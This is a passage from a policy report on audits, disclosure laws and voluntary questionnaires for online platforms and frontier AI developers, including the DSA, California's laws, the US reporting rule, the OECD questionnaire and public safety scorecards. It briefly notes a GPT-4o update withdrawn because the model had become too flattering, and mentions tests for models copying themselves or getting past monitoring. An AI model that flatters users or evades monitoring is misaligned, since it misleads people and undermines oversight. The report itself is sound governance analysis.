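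Under Article 42, each company publishes its risk assessment, the audit report and an account of its response to the auditor. It may remove material from the public version that would expose confidential information, weaken the security of the service, undermine public security or harm users. Google (2025), for example, labels the published audit of its app store "Non-Confidential Version". The company must still give regulators the complete reports and its reasons for each removal.

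The public also gets the risk assessments late, because a company need not publish them until three months after it receives the audit report. The first assessments date from 2023 but came out in November 2024.

Auditors give an opinion on each obligation. "Positive" means that they have reasonable assurance that the company complied, and "positive with comments" means the same with suggestions for improvement. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds:

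| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services compared | 19 | 23 |
| Obligations rated positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations rated positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations rated negative | 11% | 6% |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |

The overall opinions look much worse than the individual ones because a single failed obligation is generally enough to make the overall opinion negative. Nearly every platform would seem to be failing if judged only by the last row, and fine if judged only by the rows above it. KPMG, one of the main auditors, also gives inconsistent counts of negative reports. It describes 18 of the first 19 as negative in a separate article, but its percentage for that round implies 16.

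The improvement between rounds may also be smaller than it appears. The three ratings add up to 100% in each round, so they exclude every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion, and those were often the most contentious.

### Auditors who would not judge

In the first round of audits, auditors gave no opinion on whether Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress had met their central duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Commission was already investigating all four, and the auditors argued that it might hold evidence they had not seen. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) traces the practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms, and suspects that the firms mainly feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them.

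The auditors' argument for skipping obligations under investigation is weak. Any auditor may lack some evidence that a public authority holds, and the company paid for an opinion based on the evidence available. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in Article 37 that explicitly allows auditors to skip these obligations. At Facebook, the accounting firm EY skipped 14 provisions, even though it reported that the company had cooperated fully. If an AI law doesn't say whether auditors may skip obligations under investigation, there could be no audit opinion on the developers that most worry the regulator.

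FTI Consulting, which audited X, did give opinions on the duties under investigation. It was the only auditor in the first round to find that a platform had failed to manage its systemic risks properly. For example, X claimed to have written a separate assessment of data-related risks but never gave it to FTI. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation, and then hired BDO for the second round. BDO followed the industry guidance and withheld judgement on the same duties.

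Albert takes the switch as a sign that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor. The DSA at least makes the manoeuvre visible, because both audit reports are public. If the Commission alone had been able to read them, outsiders would have seen a routine change of supplier. X's new auditor still gave it a negative overall opinion in the second round, because of the number of open investigations. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram issued no overall opinion. Platforms in the same position therefore received different results, depending on how their auditors interpreted an overall opinion.

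### What the audits tested

Where auditors did give opinions, they often let the company define compliance. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, and Facebook defined that as within 72 hours. Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook audit where EY interpreted the law itself or called the company's interpretation inadequate. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY was not to give opinions on legal interpretation.

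Platforms must offer a news feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep users on this feed after they chose it. EY's audit did not mention the problem, presumably because EY had never decided what a real choice would require. Holznagel also found little sign that auditors had tested the services in any depth, for instance by sending many complaints and tracking what happened to them.

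The audits were weakest on algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY expressed no opinion on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte used similar language for TikTok and LinkedIn. The DSA requires auditors to have the technical skill to audit algorithms and gives them access to the relevant data, but the auditors instead checked that a risk assessment existed, had a scoring method and had its paperwork in order. The same firms could audit frontier AI developers this way, which would be a serious problem because the important question about a safety test is usually whether it could have detected the danger.

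KPMG likewise found that audit reports did not consistently say how the auditor had tested each obligation, so readers could not tell whether two positive opinions rested on similar evidence. Wikipedia had no negative opinions in the first round and the highest share of any service in the second, though it is unlikely to have become the most dangerous platform in Europe within a year.

The audits did make some facts public. Holznagel learned from Facebook's report that a user could break the rules on illegal content seven times in a year before facing a 24-hour block, which he thought was lenient. The third round, in late 2026, also showed that an auditor can maintain a finding that the platform disputes. Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would drive people to less safe alternatives. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk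 Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub's auditor, again FTI, rejected that argument and found the platform non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

Scott and Jahangir also found that generative AI now appears throughout the platforms' risk assessments. TikTok said it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but not how many AI-generated videos it had missed, so readers cannot tell from that number how well the labelling works.

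The Commission has acted without waiting for the auditors. By January 2026 it had sent 58 requests for information and opened 15 investigations on the basis of the answers, according to KPMG. One investigation had ended in a €120 million fine for X over transparency duties, and two had ended in binding promises by the company. Later in 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal and unsafe goods. Its ability to follow up its own questions seems to have achieved more here than the audits did.

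In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will therefore have to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks and pay for an audit, separately from its duties as a model developer under the EU's AI Act.

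### California's questions about speech

In the United States, a law like the DSA would face an obstacle it does not face in Europe, the First Amendment, which protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from being silenced. The clearest example of its effect on platform transparency is California's AB 587.

California's AB 587, enacted in 2022, required social media companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue to report to the attorney general twice a year. They had to say whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalisation, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. They also had to explain how they enforced their rules on each category and count the posts they had flagged and acted on, but the law did not require them to remove any posts. The attorney general would publish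 the reports, and a company could face a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

X sued over AB 587 in 2023, and the case depended on which test the courts applied. Laws that compel speech usually face strict scrutiny, which means they must be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling public interest, and few survive. The Supreme Court created an exception in *Zauderer* (1985). It lets the government require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about the terms on which it offers its services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate public aim and not unduly burdensome. The trial judge applied this more lenient test and let the law stand, reasoning that it only required companies to report their existing policies.

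The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in September 2024. It held that the reports were not commercial speech, because they went well beyond telling a customer the terms of a transaction. A company must take a position on some of the most contested questions in politics to say what counts as hate speech or disinformation and how to treat it. The state replied that it wanted only transparency, but the court based its decision on what companies had to disclose. It therefore applied strict scrutiny and found that the state had less intrusive options, such as asking whether a company moderated a category of speech without making it define the category. In February 2025 California settled, accepted that the provisions on content categories violated the First Amendment and agreed to pay about $345,000 of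 X's legal costs.

The law might still have failed if it had let companies answer confidentially. Three weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had considered a California law that made online businesses write reports on how their services might expose children to harmful content. Although the state had to keep those reports secret, the court found that that law probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give an opinion on what might harm children and then act on it. In the court's view, this made the companies censors for the state.

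### Whether questions about AI safety would fare better

An AI developer could argue that a safety mandate has the same defect. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so a law that makes a company describe its "catastrophic risks" forces it to speak about a contested subject in the state's terms. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it blocked California from requiring cancer warnings for glyphosate because most regulators did not agree that the weedkiller caused cancer.

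But most of the useful questions about AI safety concern facts about the developer's own product, such as how much computing power the training run used, which tests the company ran before its staff got access to the model, and how often the model got past the monitoring software. A developer can answer these without taking a view on how dangerous AI is. In 2019 the same court upheld a Berkeley, California, rule requiring phone shops to tell customers about federal guidelines on radio-frequency exposure. People disputed whether phones were dangerous, but the guidelines existed and the notice described them accurately.

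The first court test of an AI disclosure law supports this reply. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued days before the law took effect in January 2026, claiming that it compelled speech and took trade secrets without compensation. In March a federal judge refused to suspend the law. The judge reasoned that the law did not require xAI to give opinions about the value of particular datasets, and that xAI had argued in general terms that details about training data could be trade secrets without showing that its own data were unusual. This preliminary ruling by one trial judge does not bind other courts, but it distinguished AB 2013 from AB 587 as defenders of AI transparency would hope.

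Questions about internal deployment are more open to a First Amendment challenge than questions about products on sale. The *Zauderer* exception grew out of advertising, so a developer could argue that a model it doesn't offer to anyone involves no transaction and no customer to inform. The state could answer that companies have long had to report on matters they never advertise, such as the chemicals their factories release. The state's argument seems stronger when the question is factual, but the courts have not settled the issue for AI.

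Requiring developers to make judgements is riskier still. If a law required each developer to estimate the chance that its model would help someone build a biological weapon, the answer would combine test results with guesses about the world, and it would look much like the assessments in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. California's climate laws offer a rough parallel. In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a law that requires companies to report their financial risks from climate change, but it allowed a companion law on reporting their emissions to go ahead. The court gave no reasons, so the contrast is only suggestive.

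A legislature can reduce the danger by asking a company to publish and apply its own definitions, as SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, largely does for safety frameworks. This makes developers harder to compare, since two of them can define a severe risk differently. Australia's scheme would be easier to defend in an American court than Europe's. A company asked for a yes, a no or a number has little room to complain that the state is forcing it to express an opinion, and an auditor can check its answer.

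## The first reporting duties for AI developers, 2023 to January 2025

In July 2023, before any government required AI developers to answer questions about frontier models, seven leading companies promised at the White House to share information voluntarily. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). That October, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reporting. The department conducted one survey and proposed a permanent rule, but President Trump revoked the order before the rule took effect.

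### Promises at the White House and in Seoul

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitments. The companies promised to publish reports on significant new models, covering each model's safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on problems such as bias, and adversarial test results. Each company could leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if it judged that publishing them would be irresponsible.

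The companies promised governments much less. They would "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, but they did not promise to send specific documents to specific officials. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4. The promised reports covered public releases, so a company could use a model in-house without reporting on it.

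At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Samsung and Naver from South Korea, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China, made safety commitments. According to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how the company had chosen them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

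The Seoul text also provided for confidential disclosure. If companies could not publish certain details, they would share them with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". They would also explain how outsiders took part in assessing their models, "if at all", so a company that involved no outsiders could meet this commitment by saying so.

The companies partly kept their promise to publish safety policies. METR (2025) counted twelve, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By February 2025 more organisations had joined the original sixteen signatories, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), so by METR's count several signatories had no published policy.

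Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has kept a promise to share information privately. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four developers agreed to let British officials test their models before release. By late April 2024 three had not yet done so, according to a Politico investigation cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, and the public learned of this only through journalists.

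### What Executive Order 14110 required

Section 4.2 of Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to. The order defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model that met this definition was covered even if its developer had added safeguards.

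Until Commerce set its own technical criteria, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as genomes. Anyone who owned a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total power. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Real clusters run more slowly, but the threshold would still apply to hardware that could soon train a covered model.

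Developers had to report their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sabotage. They had to say who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they guarded them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued guidance on testing, these reports had to include any results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and a model's ability to copy itself. The reporting duty did not require companies to run these tests.

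The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president collect information about whether American industry can support the national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, pointed out that an order driven by worries about discrimination and lost jobs rested its testing and reporting duties on this Cold War law. Commerce later justified the reports by arguing that arms makers would want to build AI into aircraft and missile launchers, so the government had to know whether the models were reliable and secure, and what an enemy could do with them. The argument is a little strained, but it let the department ask about dangerous capabilities without a new act of Congress.

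### The pilot survey and the proposed rule

On January 26, 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. The survey covered the topics listed in the order, according to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it more broadly, saying in remarks quoted in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* that companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share their safety data.

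A White House fact sheet on the order's first anniversary listed the compulsory reports among the administration's most significant accomplishments. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), which announced the proposed permanent rule that September, mentioned the pilot without giving any findings. The proposed rule estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. That range is vague for an agency that had just surveyed the industry, but BIS may have been vague on purpose, because with so few companies an exact number could have revealed something about individual answers.

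The proposed rule would have turned the survey into a regular procedure:

| What the developer had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Email BIS about training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including plans for the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answer the questions that BIS sent in reply | 30 days after receiving them |
| Resubmit an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after BIS pointed out the gap |
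| Answer follow-up questions | 7 days, unless BIS granted an extension |
| Confirm that it had nothing new to report | Each quarter, for seven quarters after its last notice |

A developer that decided in March to start a large training run in September would have had to notify BIS by April 15, because that notice covered plans up to October 15. If BIS sent its questions promptly, it would have had the answers by the end of May, more than three months before training began. But a developer that decided on April 16 to start a large run immediately could have waited until July 15 to notify BIS, when the run might have been nearly over.

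The rule listed the order's topics, added anything else that bore on safety, reliability or national security, and left BIS to write questions after each notice rather than setting standard ones. BIS could therefore have tailored its questions to a particular model, but nothing guaranteed that two developers would get the same questions, and outsiders could not have known what BIS had asked.

The survey rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have kept the answers confidential. Officials may release an answer only if the head of the bureau decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. Anyone who wilfully leaks an answer or wilfully refuses to give one faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but BIS can also issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it. Under the survey rules, a company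 that gives a total when the question asks for specifics has not complied, and a company cannot use a non-disclosure agreement with a customer or supplier to justify withholding an answer.

The proposed procedure relied on written questions, and nobody would have audited the answers, although the Defense Production Act allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony. BIS estimated that complying would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies. That is roughly two months of one employee's time, so BIS could have asked for considerably more without overburdening companies of that size.

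### Objections, and the end of the order

Some public comments on the rule criticized its scope, and some asked for stronger questions. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds to decide who must report.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, proposed that BIS also interview developers' employees about what the models could do, what worried them about safety and security, and what they expected next. Under its proposal, companies would also forecast when they or others would build models with certain dangerous capabilities, and fill in a summary form that non-experts could understand.

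The interviews were the most useful of these proposals, because they would have given BIS a source other than the company's official answer. Forecasts are harder to use, because no auditor can show that a sincere prediction was false when the company made it.

The rule was still a proposal in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce never finalised the rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not repeal the Defense Production Act or the general survey rules. BIS had carried out its pilot before writing any new rule, so it did not need a finalised rule to send another survey.

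### Who should read which answers

Under the federal scheme every answer would have gone to one agency. Noam Kolt and nine co-authors, two of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a wider circle of readers in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, which they wrote before Commerce published its rule. They sorted information into three categories and gave each its own recipients:

| Category | Examples | Recipients |
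|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Computing power, training data and methods, location of data centres, how customers use the model | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Safety test results, dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses | Government, other developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, cases where the company's procedures failed | Government, other developers, independent experts |

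The scheme protects trade secrets by keeping competitors from learning how a company built its model. Competitors would learn from an incident report what the model did, but not its architecture or training data. Developers could also limit who sees a report inside government, for example by sending evidence of a dangerous biological capability only to a biosecurity agency.

Only developers that contribute reports would receive other companies' reports, which would give each company a reason to join. In a voluntary version, developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they reported in good faith. Rivals and experts could receive some reports with the company's name removed to protect its reputation, but the government would know which company wrote each one. Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may be able to guess the company from the tests it ran.

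If reporting were compulsory, developers might fear that their answers would be used against them in court. The paper therefore suggests legal protection for what they disclose. It also suggests sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and auditors approved by regulators to help detect it.

The unclear boundary between the categories is a weakness. A new method for controlling a model's behaviour is a safeguard, which developers would share with competitors, but it may also make the model more useful and so count as a commercial secret. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and give lists of examples rather than a precise definition. A developer could use that uncertainty to keep an awkward finding in the government-only category.

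The lists also seem to share too much with competitors. Rivals and outside experts would receive test results on whether a model can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen, along with descriptions of a company's access controls and encryption. The paper calls for recipients to have strong security, but each additional recipient is another place where a thief could steal the material. The general public would receive nothing, although much of what rivals would see, such as a plain account of an incident, would be safe to publish.

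### California's SB 1047

While Commerce was taking comments on its rule, California nearly enacted a law with a public tier, a confidential tier and an audit. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in August 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and to some modified versions on which another company had spent at least $10 million (Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

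Developers would have had to write a plan for preventing "critical harms", such as major cyberattacks or the creation of weapons of mass destruction, and be able to shut their models down. They would have sent the plan to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

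Starting in 2026, SB 1047 would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report and give the attorney general the full version on request. But the bill had no standard set of questions, and each developer would have written its own safety plan, so a clean audit might have meant quite different things for different developers.

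Much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic uses while ignoring whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

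These objections apply more strongly to safety standards and liability than to disclosure. A needless standard can make a harmless product more expensive or keep it off the market, whereas a needless report takes some staff time. Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on evidence about what AI systems can do, and developers hold much of that evidence. In his veto message, he accepted that "safety protocols must be adopted" but did not mention the audit, so it is unclear from the veto whether he would have accepted one on its own. SB 53, the successor he signed a year later, does not require an audit.

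## Voluntary questionnaires and public scorecards, 2023 to 2026

The closest things to a standard question set for AI developers arose outside the law, as neither SB 1047 nor the Commerce Department's proposed rule contained one. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a questionnaire for the G7. The Future of Life Institute surveys AI companies and grades their safety practices publicly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers out of 100 for openness. Companies can refuse to take part in any of the three, and nobody audits the answers.

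### The G7's Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of an effort they called the Hiroshima AI Process. The next year they asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organisations in 10 countries and launched it in February 2025.

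The scheme has no confidential tier. The pilot version, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), told companies to leave out "confidential or proprietary information", so the OECD received only what companies were willing to publish. Organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge and report at least once a year, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The OECD publishes the reports and lists the participants but stresses that a listing is not an endorsement or certification, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

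Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all answered in 2025, alongside telecoms companies, consultancies and research institutes. The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyses 20 submissions, and the OECD later counted 25 for the first round. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an early look at 19 of them, found that large companies concentrated on dangers such as widespread misuse, while smaller ones wrote about risks in their own sector. Companies that sell to other businesses often gave safety information to their clients privately. Every participant reported using several layers of protection against AI risks, so that answer does not help a reader tell careful companies from careless ones.

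Most of the 2025 questions were open-ended, and the companies' answers varied widely. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) attributes this variation partly to the questionnaire's lack of structure. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI developer Cohere, told an audience in Paris that Cohere had focused its response on privacy, security, data and languages, while others dealt with "more sci fi, long-term risks". MLex reports that she wished luck to the policymakers who would have to reconcile the responses, but thought it worthwhile to standardise some of the questions. The participants asked the OECD for drop-down menus and clearer guidance.

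### Ticked boxes and open answers

The OECD introduced a more structured questionnaire in May 2026. Version 2.0 has 31 questions, many with boxes to tick, and adds questions on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, which answered in 2025, is not on the list. The OECD simplified the questionnaire partly to attract small companies, which makes it less suited to distinguishing among the few frontier developers.

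The first question in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* asks how an organisation classifies AI risks. Organisations can tick a box if they "define enhanced safety measures for specific dangerous capability thresholds". Two developers could both tick it even if one adds safeguards as soon as a model gives a novice some help with a biological weapon, and the other waits until the model can guide the novice through the whole process. An analyst couldn't tell from the ticks which threshold each developer uses.

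The open question that follows asks for the "thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, may be considered 'unreasonable'". A precise answer would show at what point each of the two developers considers a risk unreasonable. But an organisation without formal thresholds may describe its policies or decision criteria instead, and a long description could hide that it has no threshold. A better version would first ask whether the organisation has a threshold, yes or no, and then ask what it is.

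In another open question, the OECD asks companies to describe briefly how they decide to deploy a model, including "who has decision authority", what evidence those people need, how they allow for the limits of their tests, who signs off and which safeguards must be in place. A company could write at length about its evidence without saying who can stop a release. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, companies can tick boxes for oversight by the board, executives or a committee, but a tick does not show which of them decides. The OECD asks about that in a further open question.

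Small choices of wording also matter. A company that publishes red-team results for one product can tick the box even if it publishes none for its most capable model, because the question covers "any of your AI products". The OECD does ask for links, so readers can check. The question about rewards for people who report flaws offers "not applicable" but no option for a company that has no such programme. The question about controls on AI agents is better because it includes "not currently implemented".

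In the OECD questionnaire, the safeguards that promote lawful use of data include a box for AI training that is a "non-consumptive use of any underlying data". Developers make similar arguments when copyright holders sue them, so a company that ticks this box has stated a legal defence without describing any precaution.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of AI and grades companies on how they manage its risks. The fourth edition of its scorecard, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), appeared in July. The institute gathered public documents and survey answers on nine companies and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and plans for keeping control of AI that exceeds human abilities. Seven outside experts graded the companies, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute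 averaged their grades.

The survey has 35 questions on matters that companies rarely publish, such as protections for whistleblowers, the terms on which outsiders test models, and safeguards for models in internal use. Five companies answered in 2026:

| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
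| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

Every company that answered the questionnaire ranks above every company that did not. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, so it raises a company's grade directly, and it also gives the experts more evidence. More careful companies may also be more willing to answer. The benefit of answering can't be large on its own, since Z.ai, which answered, finished only a hundredth of a point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

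The experts found that no company had tested the model under assessment in human uplift trials, which are controlled experiments that measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its own safety tests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold, and some now made a pause depend on what competitors did.

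The institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". It does not publish the individual experts' grades, so readers can't tell how much the experts agreed. Some indicators measure opinions or further disclosures rather than safety practices. For example, a company gets credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and for filing a Hiroshima report that nobody has checked.

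### What companies told the institute

The institute publishes the survey responses side by side. One question is which of these five elements of an emergency plan for AI the company has: a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, a tested ability to tighten the model's safeguards, a live drill in the past year, a written plan with a named commander and round-the-clock staff, and 24-hour contacts with government agencies.

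Z.ai ticked all five. A year earlier, under its former name Zhipu AI, it had ticked everything except the drill. OpenAI ticked only "other" and wrote several paragraphs. It said it could withdraw models worldwide, citing a GPT-4o update it reversed in 2025 because the model had become too flattering. It also described response plans and on-call staff, but did not mention a live drill or 24-hour contacts with government agencies, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI lacks these or left them out.

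Z.ai's answer covers every element but gives no evidence. OpenAI's leaves some elements out, though it describes an event that outsiders could see. The institute could get both full coverage and evidence by requiring developers to answer yes or no on each element, then give the date and result of the most recent test.

OpenAI gave a much clearer answer to a more tightly worded question. The institute asked whether companies had a written policy of notifying authorities when a model proves too dangerous to release. OpenAI chose "no policy" in both 2025 and 2026, and the institute recommended that it commit to notifying authorities. Google DeepMind chose "other" and quoted its safety framework, under which it will "aim to share relevant information" with governments where appropriate. That aim falls short of the requirement the question asked about, though it sounds better than "no policy".

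A new follow-up question in 2026 showed how companies stretch the definition of an independent tester. The institute first asked whether independent organisations had tested the company's latest model before release, defining them as organisations with no financial or governance ties to the company. OpenAI said yes and named several. When asked about each organisation's ties, it listed only METR and the US and British government institutes as having no financial ties. METR had not evaluated the model, GPT-5.5, because it lacked capacity, so the only organisations on OpenAI's list that had tested the model and met the institute's definition were government bodies. Google DeepMind defended its own payments to testers as fair compensation that never depended on their conclusions.

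A company that answers a survey question precisely can look worse than one that answers vaguely. In 2025, when the Future of Life Institute asked for the number of technical staff on each safety team, xAI reported three people on one team and one on another. Zhipu AI called the figure confidential, and OpenAI said only that it had multiple teams. In 2026 Z.ai reported "10+", OpenAI and Anthropic named areas of safety research but gave no numbers, and xAI did not return the survey. OpenAI's list of eight research areas looks more impressive than the four people xAI reported, although it doesn't answer the question. A regulator would have to treat such a response as incomplete, as Australia's regulator did with Twitter.

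Respondents also objected to the wording of some questions. When asked to mark which kinds of retaliation against whistleblowers it prohibited, one company replied that its policy banned all retaliation and that the law already counted dismissal and demotion as retaliation. A reviewer who only counted ticks would have given it a lower score even though its rule was broader. OpenAI said it had not tested the worst case by training GPT-5.5 to excel at dangerous tasks, and argued that this was unnecessary because it does not release the model's weights. It had instead tested versions of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests.

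The published responses contain at least one apparent copying error. An answer listed under OpenAI's name, about changes to a model after its final safety tests, refers to "3.1 Pro", which is a Google model, and matches Google DeepMind's answer word for word. The survey also listed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the models to describe, though both companies wrote about newer ones. A government that compared developers this way would need to let each one check its entry before publication, as eSafety does.

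### A hundred points for openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose, not how safe they are. For example, a company earns a point for disclosing its risk thresholds, whether they are strict or lax. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use.

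Two researchers score each indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to respond to its draft scores. The companies clarified, corrected or updated an average of 19 disclosures, and their scores rose by almost 10 points. This right of reply corrects mistakes, but it also favours companies that can spare staff to argue their case.

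Some public disclosures are also very hard to find. For six companies that submitted no report, the researchers searched for the information themselves and had an AI agent do the same. On average, for each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on eight. A standard form would put these disclosures in one place.

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The highest score rose from 54 for Meta in 2023 to 85 the next year and 95 for IBM in 2025. Amazon had the lowest score in 2023, at 12, and Midjourney and xAI shared the lowest in 2025, at 14. Five of the largest developers have been in all three editions:

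| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

In one passage Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 and Meta 28 for 2025, which do not fit the yearly changes they report elsewhere.

### Why the average rose and fell

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports and then published them. Each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some of these disclosures were easy to make, and several companies gained points by stating that they had used no human labour to create training data.

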